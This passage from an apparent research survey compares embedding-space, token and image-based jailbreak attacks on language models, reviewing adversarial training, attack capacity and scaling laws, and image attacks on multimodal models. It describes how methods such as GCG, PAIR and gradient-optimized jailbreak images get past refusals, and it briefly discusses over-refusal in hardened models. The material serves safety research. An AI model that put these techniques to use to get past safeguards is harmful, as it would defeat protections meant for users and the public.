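Perturbations that leave the text unchanged in this sense may still hurt performance. In the same experiments, a model trained without the new method averaged 55.2 under normal conditions and 37.5 under five kinds of disturbance. These scores are only loosely comparable to the rounding result, because one of the five disturbances changed actual words and the rounding test used only single-step perturbations. The scores also measure performance on tasks such as classifying news articles, not resistance to harmful requests.

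In the deadlock attack, the vector is so far from the vocabulary that rounding it to the nearest token produces a different input without the same effect. In the continual-learning experiments, the vectors are so close to their original tokens that rounding restores the original text. Both results suggest that the effect depends on positions in the space that no token occupies. They don't prove that no text can have the same effect, because rounding yields only one of many possible strings. For refusal, effective strings often exist far from the rounded one, and token attacks find them given enough computing time.

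### Do both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness?

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while training it and teach it to respond safely to the attacks. If these attacks change only embeddings, and the model afterwards resists token attacks too, the two kinds of attack must have something in common.

Xhonneux and colleagues carried out this test on five small open models. For each harmful request x, their method first looks for the change δ to the embeddings E(x) that makes a harmful reply most probable, with the change at each position no longer than ε:

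δ* = argmax log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ).

It then adjusts the model's weights to lower

log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ*) − log p(refusal | E(x) + δ*),

so that refusal becomes more probable on the altered input and the harmful reply less so. The search starts again at each training step, because the model has changed in the meantime. One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, and another penalizes it for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

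For the three largest models, ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average size of a token embedding. A region that small around a token probably contains no other token, so the perturbations hardly ever produced a different wording, let alone a token attack. Yet the models became much more resistant to GCG, whose success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral, from 70% to 5% on Gemma and from 42.5% to 5% on Llama 2. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on two models without any attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, or one request, so the protection came from the perturbed embeddings.

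Two results suggest that the training did more than make the gradients uninformative. If that were its only effect, GCG might have failed to find good candidates that still existed. But embedding-space attacks without a distance limit, which also rely on gradients, still broke every trained model. The training also protected against AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm rather than gradients. AutoDAN's success rate on Mistral fell from 65% to zero.

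Xhonneux and colleagues also compared variants of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' resistance to embedding-space attacks and their resistance to GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four variants, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The result agrees with the larger comparison by Beyer and colleagues.

The protection has two large gaps. Attacks that can move vectors any distance still succeed, so the training has made only the area around ordinary requests safer. Rewording a request in natural language also often works. PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another model's refusal, worked on 77.5% of requests to the trained Mistral, down from 90% before training.

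*MixAT* (2025) examines the second gap by comparing models trained on perturbed embeddings, on reworded requests, and on a mixture of the two. The table gives attack success rates for two of its models. The last column for each model counts a request as successful if it worked in its original form or through any of six attacks.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: GCG | Llama 3 8B: PAIR | Llama 3 8B: any | Qwen2.5 14B: GCG | Qwen2.5 14B: PAIR | Qwen2.5 14B: any |
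|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 70% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Reworded requests | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% | 67.5% | 50% | 85% |
| Mixture | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Training on perturbed embeddings greatly reduces GCG's success but leaves PAIR's almost unchanged. Training on rewordings does the reverse. With only 40 requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but on both models the contrast between GCG and PAIR is far larger than that.

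The results also suggest that GCG, although it searches over tokens, has more in common with embedding-space attacks than with the rewordings that a person might write. *MixAT* tests a Zephyr model that other researchers had trained on GCG's token strings. GCG never succeeded against this model, but an attack that rewrites requests with persuasive arguments succeeded 65% of the time. Against a Zephyr model trained on perturbed embeddings, the persuasive attack succeeded 40% of the time and GCG 5%. Both kinds of training thus protected much better against GCG than against the persuasive attack.

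Some of these rates are unreliable. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests to the model trained on GCG strings, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5% for the same model. PAIR relies on another language model to write its attempts, so its results can vary with the setup. The persuasive attack supports the comparison better because one team tested both Zephyr models with it.

*MixAT* offers a geometric explanation for the gap. Rewording a request changes its tokens, so its embeddings lie well outside the small region around the original wording. The mixed method rewords a request first and then perturbs the new version's embeddings. The resulting inputs are less similar to the original request than those from either method alone, and closer to GCG's strings. If the position of the small region matters, this combination should work better than alternating between plain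 rewordings and perturbed originals. On Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests with the combination, compared with 37.5% with alternation.

The trained models resist attacks partly because they refuse too much. Of 250 harmless requests that look harmful, the original Llama 3 complied with 98%, the version trained on perturbed embeddings with 48%, and the version trained on the mixture with 40%. A model that refuses half of such requests will resist some attacks without having learned to recognize them. But excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding-trained model still complied with 70% of harmful requests under PAIR.

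Two years after the first experiments, Fu and Wang (2026) gave a mathematical explanation for why training against attacks on embeddings also protects a model against attacks on tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* analyzes a simplified transformer that receives several examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the answer for a new case. During training, an attacker may shift each example's embedding by up to ε. During testing, an attacker alters some of the examples before the model converts them to embeddings. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's error under the test-time attack, and the limit falls as ε grows.

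The limit also depends on how strongly the embedding step stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. If it stretches some directions strongly, even a modest change to an example could produce larger changes in the embeddings than those used in training. Fu and Wang find that very strong shrinking is also a problem. They therefore add a penalty for uneven stretching to the training method, and report a better balance between resistance and usefulness on six language models and six attacks.

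However, the proof doesn't explain how protection against changes to vectors extends to changes to tokens. Reducing the upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the bound doesn't account for Xhonneux and colleagues' finding that a larger ε made models less useful. More importantly, the examples in Fu and Wang's simplified model are lists of real numbers, which an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts within a set limit. The proof therefore connects one continuous space with another and doesn't model the jump from one token to another.

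## Is the cause continuity or the number of dimensions an attacker controls?

An attacker who controls one input vector can dictate much more of a model's output than an attacker who controls one token. Most of this difference comes from the amount of information in a vector, which depends on how many numbers it contains. In a test on one small model, tokens gave more control than vectors per bit of information. Continuity therefore isn't needed to explain how much an attacker can control. It may still explain how quickly an attacker finds a working input, because counting bits doesn't measure search effort.

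### Forcing an exact continuation

Refusal is a poor task for measuring control precisely because someone has to judge whether each reply is harmful. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, instead tried to make models write exact strings of random tokens. Each test starts with a random context and a random target of t tokens. The attacker may change the embedding vectors of the first a tokens of the context. The attack succeeds if the model, always picking its most probable next token, then writes the whole target. Because the target is random, the model's usual predictions don't help the attacker, and each token is an independent choice among about 50,000.

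Short targets usually work and long ones usually fail. Fort fitted a curve to the results and read off t_max, the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%. The text defines success as reproducing the whole target, but the graphs show the share of target tokens that came out right, so the 50% may refer to tokens rather than attempts. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, t_max grew in proportion to the number of positions:

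t_max = κa.

The attack multiplier, κ, is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per input position they control. In Pythia-1.4B, one of EleutherAI's open models, κ is 128, so an attacker who controls two positions can dictate about 256 tokens. Those positions need not be next to the target tokens. In the smallest Pythia model, the multiplier stayed the same with up to 100 random tokens in between, and it was still about 8 with 2,000.

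Fort also gave the attacker less freedom in two ways. In some tests the attacker could change only a random fraction f of the numbers in each vector. In others, a single change had to work on n contexts at once, each with its own target. The results followed

t_max = κfa/n,

so an attacker with half the numbers could dictate half as much text. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the number of dimensions matters. The numbers are just as continuous when the attacker controls an eighth of them as when the attacker controls them all, yet control falls in proportion.

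### Control per bit

Fort's hypothesis is that an attack works when the attacker has enough possible inputs compared with the number of possible outputs. Both can be counted in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vᵗ possible targets, so picking one takes t log₂V bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each gives the attacker dp bits per position. That position dictates κ tokens, or κ log₂V bits of output. Dividing input bits by output bits gives the attack resistance χ (chi):

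χ = dp / (κ log₂V).

At χ = 1, each input bit would fix one output bit. At higher values, the attacker fixes fewer output bits per input bit.

Each vector in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, so it holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. The model's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so one token holds log₂ 50,304, or about 15.6 bits. A multiplier of 24.2 means that an attacker who controls one vector can dictate 24.2 tokens of output, which is 24.2 × 15.6 = 378 bits. The attack resistance is the number of input bits the attacker controls per bit of output dictated, or 8,192/378 = 21.7.

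For comparison, Fort ran a token attack on the same model. At each position in order, it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best. Forcing one random token took 11.7 positions, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. The average multiplier was 0.12. A token attacker controls log₂V bits per position, so log₂V cancels in the formula and the attack resistance is 1/0.12, or 8.3.

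| Pythia-70M, per input position | Vector | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits the attacker controls | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens dictated (attack multiplier) | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Output bits dictated | 378 | 1.9 |
| Input bits per output bit (attack resistance) | 21.7 | 8.3 |

A vector contains about 524 times as many bits as a token, but an attacker can use it to control only about 200 times as much text. Vectors therefore needed 2.6 times as many input bits per output bit as tokens did. If continuity gave the attacker power beyond the extra information, they should have needed fewer. Fort attributes the result to training, which taught the model to respond to tokens but included nothing like the optimized vectors.

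The paper contains two slips that affect how the comparison reads. It says a 512-number vector has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values. At 16 bits per number, the correct count is 2⁸¹⁹², which the paper does use for its resistance figures. It also claims in its introduction that the two attacks agree within a factor of 2, but the factor in its table is 2.6.

The abstract describes attack resistance as "remarkably constant" at about 16 to 25. That is nearly right for the five Pythia models, which range from 15.0 to 25.0, but resistance is 28.9 for a small model trained on children's stories and 49.0 for Microsoft's Phi-1. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet Phi-1's multiplier is 43 and Pythia-1.4B's is 128. The number of dimensions roughly determines how much an attacker controls, but something else about a model can change that amount threefold.

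### Is the tokens' lead real?

Fort's token search was greedy, meaning it never reconsidered an earlier choice. A search that did would probably need fewer tokens, which would lower the tokens' resistance and increase their lead per bit.

Better search can't close the whole gap between token and vector attacks. An attacker with a token positions has only Vᵃ possible inputs, so the model can give at most Vᵃ different outputs. There are Vᵗ possible targets of t tokens, so an attacker who can reach all of them needs at least t positions. The token multiplier for random targets therefore can't exceed 1, compared with the 24.2 that Fort measured for vectors. Even with a perfect token search on Pythia-70M, the vector attacker would have about 24 times as much control per position.

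The tokens' lead per bit is less certain. Fort averaged the three token results "using the squares of their errors", and the published multiplier of 0.12 matches an average that gives the least certain results the most weight. The usual method, which gives the most certain results the most weight, would put the multiplier at about 0.1 and the resistance at about 10, reducing the lead to roughly a factor of two.

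Counting all 16 bits used to store each number may also overstate how many bits of a vector an attacker can use. The model might not respond to the smallest differences between numbers, and Fort suspects that it doesn't. If only 6.1 of the 16 bits affected the output, one vector would offer about 3,140 usable bits and its resistance would be 8.3, the same as for tokens. Nobody measured the usable precision in this experiment, so the result is compatible with vectors and tokens giving equal control per bit. If fewer than 6.1 bits were usable, vectors would give more control per bit than tokens.

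### How much text fits in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) nearly repeated the vector half of Fort's experiment, though they were studying compression rather than attacks. They placed one free vector in front of a passage and optimized it until a model with unchanged weights could reproduce the text. With a vector of 4,096 numbers, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from a book. It reproduced only 792 tokens when the passage consisted of random words, because it could no longer predict some of the text without the vector's help.

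The results for random words are the ones to compare with Fort's. The last column of the table shows what Fort's formula gives for them, again with 16 bits per number.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Attack multiplier, Fort | Random-text tokens from one vector, Kuratov and colleagues | Input bits per output bit, from the random-text result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 12.1 |
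| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 141 | 18.6 |
| OLMo 1B | 2,048 | not tested | 249 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | not tested | 316 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | not tested | 792 | 4.9 |

The two sets of results agree closely for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B but differ by a factor of 1.8 for Pythia-160M. Some difference is expected because Kuratov and colleagues optimized for longer and accepted a passage if 99% of its tokens were right. They also sampled random words rather than random tokens, which they say may slightly overstate capacity because one word can consist of several tokens.

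Newer models can store much more text in a vector of the same size. OLMo 1B and Llama 3.2 1B have 2,048 numbers per vector, like Pythia-1.4B, but reproduced 1.8 and 2.3 times as much random text. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining lets a model use more of the available capacity. Attack resistance therefore varies between language models, and on the two Llama models it is lower for vectors than the 8.3 that Fort found for tokens on Pythia-70M. Vectors might be more efficient than tokens on Llama, or tokens might have become more efficient by the same amount. Kuratov and colleagues didn't test token prompts, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

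The linear law extended to more positions than Fort used. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, almost the longest text it can process. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, somewhat less than 16 times the number it could reproduce from one.

A model can meet the 99% criterion and still fail to reproduce the text from its own output. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, so one error could not cause another. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the few remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens. When three Llama models had to continue from their own output, they went wrong immediately and got less than 1% of the text right. Tarasov and colleagues therefore add one token at a time to the target and continue only if the model reproduces everything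 so far without an error.

Even by this stricter standard, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430 tokens of book text from one vector, compared with 160 in the 2025 experiment. Information gain is a better measure, because a model can predict some of a book without the vector. It is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. For Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 793 bits in the 2025 experiment to 1,639, and another change to the optimization raised it to 1,874. With the same change, SmolLM2, another small model, could reproduce 957 tokens instead of 335.

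These gains came from better searches on fixed models, so the early figures understated what vectors can do. A similar doubling on Pythia-70M would cut its vector resistance from 21.7 to about 10, close to the figure for tokens. Better searches could improve the results for both vectors and tokens, so a difference of 2.6 on one model is too small to rank them. Tarasov and colleagues also found that capacity falls when they remove a model's later layers, so capacity doesn't depend only on the number of input dimensions.

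### Why more dimensions give more control

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) constructs a transformer that can be made to write any text of a given length by changing one vector. The vector holds one number for each output token. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and an attacker wants the model to write tokens 4, 2 and 5. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 5 gives the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.8). At each step the network reads the next number and writes the matching token. This vector can select any of 5³ = 125 outputs, whereas a single input token could select only five.

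The construction needs enough dimensions but hardly any continuity. Each number takes one of only five values, and the transformer would work just as well without the values in between.

The same counting applies when the model must respond to a user. With a vocabulary of five tokens, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token question. A one-token prompt can select at most five of these assignments, but in another transformer that Petrov and colleagues construct, one vector can select any of the 3,125.

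Ordinary models don't work as lookup tables, so they use much less of this capacity. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. That is more than the 32,000 possible choices of one token could produce, but a tiny share of the 32,000¹⁰ possible ten-token texts.

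Petrov and colleagues also identify a limit on what vectors can do to a fixed model. A learned prefix placed before the user's text can take attention away from that text, but it can't change how a layer divides the remaining attention among the words. If a layer gives one word twice as much attention as another, it still does after the prefix is added. In a small demonstration, a model that sorted numbers in ascending order learned to sort them in descending order through full fine-tuning, but not through a prefix. They conclude that such methods can bring out skills a model already has but may fail to teach it new ones. This limit may offer little protection against attacks on refusal, since a model that refuses a request may already be able to answer it. The proof also doesn't cover free vectors placed after the user's text, which is where Schwinn and colleagues put theirs.

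Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove an upper limit that replaces the nominal 16 bits with a model's usable precision. Let r be the largest size that a number in a vector can have, and let ε be the smallest difference to which the model responds. Each number then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, and m vectors of d numbers have at most

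(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable settings. The model can't give more different outputs than it has distinguishable inputs. If n is the output length in tokens, it can therefore produce every possible text of that length only if

n ≤ m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

This is Fort's linear law with an upper limit on the multiplier. If the model distinguished 64 values of each number, or six bits, the limit for Pythia-70M would be 512 × 6/15.6, or about 197 tokens per position, compared with the 24 Fort measured. Meyer and colleagues report that measured capacities are within a factor of ten of their limit across the models they tested. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that the advantage of soft prompts over text prompts grows at most linearly with prompt length.

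Models stay below the limit partly because many different vectors produce the same text, which leaves fewer vectors to represent other texts. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the optimization for one passage from different starting points, the solutions were scattered across the space.

### Dimension and small changes

Fort's attacker could move vectors any distance, and so could the vectors in the capacity experiments. Research on image classifiers asks how dimension matters when each change must be small. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about tiny changes, which assumes that the typical weight stays the same however many inputs a network has. In practice, developers give a network with d inputs starting weights of typical size 1/√d, so that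 signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. If every input changes by ε in the worst direction, the total effect is about

d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore doubles the effect of the worst small change instead of quadrupling it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for most common types of network before training, and their experiments show that the dependence on dimension persists after training. But it weakens and eventually disappears when training strongly penalizes sensitivity to the input, so a high-dimensional input doesn't necessarily make a model more vulnerable. All the inputs in these experiments are continuous, whatever their dimension, so continuity can't account for the difference in vulnerability.

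A larger image also requires a different network, which makes it harder to tell how much the extra numbers help the attacker. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) avoids this problem by keeping the images at 150,528 numbers and limiting the attacker's changes to a chosen subset of directions. Fort's tests with a fraction of each vector use much the same design on a language model.

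### Capacity and ease of search

An attack on refusal needs much less control than Fort's task. Suppose a model gives an opening that agrees to the request a probability of 0.001. Making that opening nearly certain takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. At the rates for Pythia-70M, a token attacker would need 83 input bits, or between five and six tokens, and a vector attacker would need less than 3% of one vector. These rates come from random targets on a tiny model, so they are only a rough guide, and a hardened model might give the opening a far lower probability. Still, the calculation suggests that a short string of tokens often has enough capacity to get past a safeguard. If so, token attacks take a long time to compute because the right string is hard to find.

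Fort's experiment shows that capacity and effort can differ greatly. To force a single random token, the token search had to run the model nearly 600,000 times, once for each vocabulary entry at about 12 positions. The vector attack took a few hundred gradient steps to force a much longer target. This difference in effort doesn't affect attack resistance, which depends only on the bits available and the text produced.

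Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that searching for tokens can be extremely hard. Deciding whether a token prompt of reasonable length will make a given transformer give the desired answers is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows only moderately with its size. They prove this by constructing a transformer for which a successful prompt would also solve a standard logic puzzle, in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds.

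The theorem is about the hardest cases, and attackers regularly find token prompts for real models. It also doesn't prove that vectors are easy to find. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to succeed on neural networks in general, although it works well in the attacks measured so far. The theorem makes it plausible that discreteness adds to the search effort, but it doesn't show how much of the measured gap discreteness causes. The number of dimensions also adds to the effort, as the worked example with 4,096 dimensions showed.

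To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to let both attackers control the same number of bits from the start. Fort instead divides by the number of bits afterwards, which assumes that control stays proportional to bits over a 500-fold range. Tests in which the attacker changes only a fraction of each vector only partly support this assumption, because even an eighth of a vector in Pythia-1.4B has 4,096 bits, about 260 times as many as a token. If control were proportional to bits over the whole range, changing two or three of the 512 numbers in a Pythia-70M vector would give an attacker as much control as choosing one token.

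A fairer test would compare three attackers. The first could make fine adjustments to one or two numbers at each position, with about 50,000 settings in total, the second could choose among the model's 50,000 tokens, and the third could choose among 50,000 arbitrary vectors. If fine adjustment worked much better than the arbitrary vectors, continuity would be the likely reason, provided that both sets of inputs were equally unfamiliar to the model and had similar effects on it. If the tokens worked much better than the arbitrary vectors, the reason would be that the model had learned to respond to its tokens. Fort's comparison mixes these effects, so continuity might give an attacker an advantage that the unfamiliarity of the vectors cancels out. The test would also need to measure whether the attacks overcome refusal, because Fort measured control over random text and not whether any safeguard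 failed.

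## What do attacks through images add?

An attacker who uses images needs access to the model's internals only while preparing the attack, because any user could upload the finished image. Free vectors have to be inserted directly into the model. In an early experiment in 2023, attack images broke every multimodal model tested while text attacks mostly failed, but the text attacks also failed to find text inputs that were known to work. Some models convert images into discrete codes, which allows a partial test of whether continuity explains the success of image attacks. The conversion blocks the gradient, but attackers can approximate the gradient, and the codes then seem to give little protection. Attack images rarely work on models other than the ones they were optimized for.

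### Two ways for an image to enter a language model

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of vectors. In an adapter model, a small second network maps these vectors into the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them alongside the text. The mapped vectors are in effect a soft prompt. An attacker can change them only by changing the pixels, so some vectors may be impossible to produce, but gradients can still be computed from the reply back to the image.

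Other models add a rounding step, which Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. The model replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training. The image becomes a sequence of discrete codes, much like text.

Suppose the codebook consists of the five dots from the earlier example. The encoder's output (2.4, 3) becomes (2, 3), and (2.6, 3) becomes (3, 3). Moving the first number from 2.4 to 2.45 doesn't change the code, so the gradient there is zero. Moving it from 2.49 to 2.51 changes the code from (2, 3) to (3, 3). An attacker who calculates the gradient therefore gets zero almost everywhere and can't tell from it which way to move.

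Comparing the two designs tests continuity only partly, because an attacker can adjust pixels finely in both and the encoder in front of the codebook is still smooth. The models also differ in their training.

### Images and the text attacks of 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chat models write toxic phrases of one to three tokens. An attempt succeeded if the target phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. They first used two existing token attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which could each choose up to 30 tokens. The table gives success rates when the chosen tokens came after the user's question.

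| Model | Safety training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | None | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 8% | 1% |

The low success rate on Vicuna could be due to a weak attack rather than effective safety training. ARCA's success rate on LLaMA, which had no safety training, fell from 61% to 2% when the attacker's tokens came before the question instead of after it.

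Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions to find out how weak the attacks were. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put many strings in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. They tried every string of a given length or, where there were too many, a million random ones. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but if the preceding string opens a bracket, it may write a closing bracket instead. They then chose outputs that about one string in a million produced, and tested whether each attack could find such a string.

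ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, which makes more solutions available, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force had already found a working string for every case, so each failure was due to the search method.

A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a working string exists, and an attack that finds existing strings 11.1% of the time finds nothing. The chance that a working string exists falls only to 47%. The 11.1% figure comes from GPT-2 and deliberately rare outputs, so it doesn't measure how often ARCA finds existing strings for Vicuna, but Carlini and colleagues expected models with safety training to be harder to attack.

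Their image attack used the same set of toxic phrases and succeeded 100% of the time on every model they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The result for Mini GPT-4 is the most informative because its developers added image input to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The image attack therefore always succeeded on the same language model that the text attacks had broken at most 8% of the time.

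Carlini and colleagues attribute the ease of the image attack to the continuous domain of images. However, their attacker could set every pixel of an image but only 30 tokens of text, so the two attacks also differed in how many inputs the attacker controlled. The models' designs mattered too. The attack changed the starting image by an average of 0.86 on LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 on the others, measured as the length of the change. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5.

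Vectors derived from images could make these models produce harmful output, so Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks could do the same. Later token attacks confirmed the conjecture.

### Attacking a model that reads images as codes

Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, converts each image into 1,024 codes. This conversion includes a rounding step, which prevents an attacker from calculating a gradient through it. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to imitate the conversion with a continuous function. They could then calculate a gradient and adjust the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help.

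They built one version that produces free vectors in the language model's embedding space and another that produces weighted mixtures of the model's real codes. The table shows results on 80 harmful requests for both versions and for GCG, which optimized 20 text tokens for the same purpose.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | New input for each request | Same images with real rounding restored | One input for all requests, best result |
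|---|---|---|---|
| Images, free vectors | 70.0% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| Images, mixtures of codes | 71.3% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Text, GCG | 63.8% | No rounding involved | 50.0% |

The paper's headline figure is 72.5%, the success rate of a single image that Rando and colleagues optimized on other requests. The rate for a single text string was well below that, at 50%. But the image comes from the free-vector version, and none of that version's images for individual requests worked once Chameleon used its real codes again. Rando and colleagues don't report the same test for the 72.5% image. With the approximation in place, the model has a continuous image input, so the result is better evidence about continuous inputs than about codes.

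The 47.5% in the middle column is the best estimate of how often an image attack would succeed against Chameleon as people use it. On the real model, the text attack did better, succeeding on 51 of the 80 requests compared with 38 for the image attack. The 47.5% may slightly overstate the image attack's success, because the rate ranged from 0% to 47.5% depending on one setting of the approximation, and the table gives the highest result.

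This doesn't prove that the codes protected Chameleon. The attacker optimized the images against an imitation of the rounding step, and an image can fail on the real model because the imitation was inaccurate. An attack that used the real codes during the search might have done better.

Rando and colleagues also estimate that the image attack took about a third of the computation that GCG needed, while optimizing 50 times as many input tokens. Both attacks needed about 100 steps to succeed. Suppose a forward pass over one token takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes three. An image step runs forward and backward once over 1,024 tokens, which takes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 units. A GCG step tests 512 candidate strings of 20 tokens and calculates one gradient, which takes 512 × 20 + 3 × 20 = 10,300 units, or about 2.5 times as many. The ratio would probably be higher if the count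 included the target opening, which GCG has to process again for every candidate.

This ratio is far smaller than the ratios in the hundreds for embedding-space attacks, mainly because the image occupies so many positions. If it occupied 20 positions and the attack still took 100 steps, each image step would take 80 units and the ratio would be about 130. But an attacker with fewer positions would also have less control, and might need more steps or fail.

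The difference in positions makes it hard to tell how much the continuous search contributed. By Fort's linear law, an attacker with 1,024 positions should be able to dictate about 50 times as much output as one with 20, whether or not the search is continuous. A fairer comparison would give GCG 1,024 text tokens or limit the image attack to 20 codes.

On a version of Chameleon hardened with circuit breakers, hardly any attacks worked, even with the approximation. Images optimized for individual requests succeeded on 0% and 3.8% of requests, and GCG succeeded on 10%. The best single image for all requests reached 10%, compared with 5% for the best single string. The hardening used only text but also protected against images. However, early embedding-space attacks on circuit breakers also had low success rates until Schwinn and Geisler improved them. Carlini and colleagues' test cases are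 another reason to treat these low rates with caution.

Another common defence, a filter that rejects improbable inputs, would be less useful against image attacks. The model assigned GCG's strings a much lower probability than ordinary text, but it assigned the attack images a slightly higher probability than ordinary images.

### Do the codes protect a model or only block the gradient?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoided the problem of an inaccurate imitation by running the model with its real codebook. Their attack ignores the rounding only when it calculates the gradient, as if each vector had passed through unchanged. This makes the gradient approximate, but every successful attack works against the real codes.

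They tested a model based on Llama 2 that answers questions about pictures. Its average accuracy fell from 66.9% on ordinary pictures to 10.0% when the attacker could change each pixel by at most two of its 255 brightness steps, and to 6.4% with four steps. Rounding did not absorb these small changes, though in principle it could have. On two related models, even failed attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 codes.

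Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the encoder to give similar vectors for original and attacked pictures, without changing the codebook or the language model. Accuracy under the two-step attack rose from 10.0% to 47.1%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 66.9% to 59.1%. Both versions of the model took discrete codes as input, so the extra resistance came from the encoder.

These experiments mostly measure wrong answers, which may be easier to cause than compliance with a harmful request. In a few examples, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also made the model write captions of their choice, including a request to transfer money, but they didn't test refusal systematically.

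Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Q-MLLM*, 2025) argue that codes do protect a model. They added codebooks to an adapter model, which then resisted 98.4% of attacks on average, compared with 49.5% for the baseline LLaVA model. It resisted every attack of one type that optimizes images with gradients. They attribute this to the blocked gradient. But the approximations in the other two experiments get around a blocked gradient, so the result is evidence of lasting protection only if the attacks in this test could get around it too.

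Besides rounding, Zhao and colleagues' design adds a detector that rejects pictures resembling known harmful categories, and it uses a different language model from the baseline's. It resisted more than 96% of attacks that write or draw the harmful request in the picture. Those attacks use no gradient, so blocking the gradient can't explain this resistance, which they attribute to the loss of detail in rounding.

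On balance, discrete codes seem mainly to obstruct the gradient. The evidence is strong for attacks on accuracy, where small changes to an image defeated the real codes almost completely. It is weaker for attacks on refusal, because the best attack on Chameleon's real codes worked on fewer than half of the requests.

### Images that work on only one model

An attacker without a copy of the target model can optimize an image on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried this with more than 40 open adapter models. An optimized image always jailbroke the model it was made for in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. It had almost no effect on other models, even ones with the same image encoder or language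 model.

An image optimized against eight models together broke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. The optimization took about as many steps as it did for one model. Images worked on other models only if those models were near-copies of the attacked one. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, an image optimized against one raised the other's score for harmful and useful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Images optimized against eight near-copies of a target usually worked on it almost as well as a direct attack.

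Poor transfer hinders attackers who can't inspect their target model, but it would not hinder a policy in training, which is usually scored by the same reward model throughout and doesn't need outputs that work against any other.

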